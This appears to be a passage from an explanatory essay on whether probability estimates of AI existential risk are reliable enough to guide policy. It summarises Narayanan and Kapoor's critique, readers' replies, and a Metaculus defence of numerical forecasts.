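*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the expected loss from an event as its probability times the average loss if it happens. A donor who also cares about deaths in lesser disasters therefore can't choose what to fund by existential risk alone.

### The case against using AI extinction probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on probability estimates of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they accept forecasting as research but worry that governments might use the forecasts to restrict people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, without being able to justify the numbers to the people affected.

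Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles extinction caused by AI. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory, as scientists partly can for asteroids, but nobody has such a theory of technological progress and government. That leaves personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the upper-quartile forecast among AI experts was at least 100 times the lower-quartile forecast among superforecasters.

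A good track record would not help much, they argue, because it is weak evidence of skill with rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a number below 1%. Someone would need around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the more accurate one score higher under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 questions would be enough under the first rule, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. With enough rare events to ask about, testers can therefore detect this kind of exaggeration. It is harder to tell whether skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to AI.

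Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI is extremely powerful are more likely to work on it or forecast it. Scoring rules may raise the estimates further, because they reward forecasters for reporting the mean of their beliefs, while "true belief" may sound more like the median. For the speculative threat, the median is 0.1% and the mean is 1.2%. But the mean is the right number for a bet or an expected loss, so this difference is a reason to label the figure clearly, not evidence that it is wrong.

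They warn that even a small probability can justify almost anything if someone multiplies it by the value of all future lives. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God because the possible reward is infinite. Whether the risk is 1% or 0.01% then matters a great deal, and they think nobody can tell which is closer to the truth.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident of that either. Another reader, supporting their case, added that the probability of an AI catastrophe depends on what people do to prevent it, and that there is no clear baseline without prevention, because companies make their systems more controllable just to sell better products.

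An employee of Metaculus, writing in a personal capacity, defended numerical forecasts by arguing that words such as "negligible" are forecasts too, and that people interpret them very differently. Numbers also show how opinion changes. Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, and Russia invaded on 24 February. That is an impressive record for one question, but Narayanan and Kapoor think past cases help forecasters predict events such as wars.

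An example in the defence unintentionally shows another advantage of numbers. In it, someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%, and would raise the extinction risk to 1 in 1,000 after such an attack. These numbers can't all be right, because a 1% chance of facing a 1 in 1,000 risk already contributes 1 in 100,000, ten times the stated total. Nobody could have found the mistake if the person had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "worrying" instead.

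Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong argument against a government treating a 3% estimate as a measurement, but they do not show that the risk from AI is small. Without a usable number, AI would have no position in a ranking by probability, and its absence would not mean that asteroids are the greater danger. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The first reader also wanted such policies to help if the risk is high.
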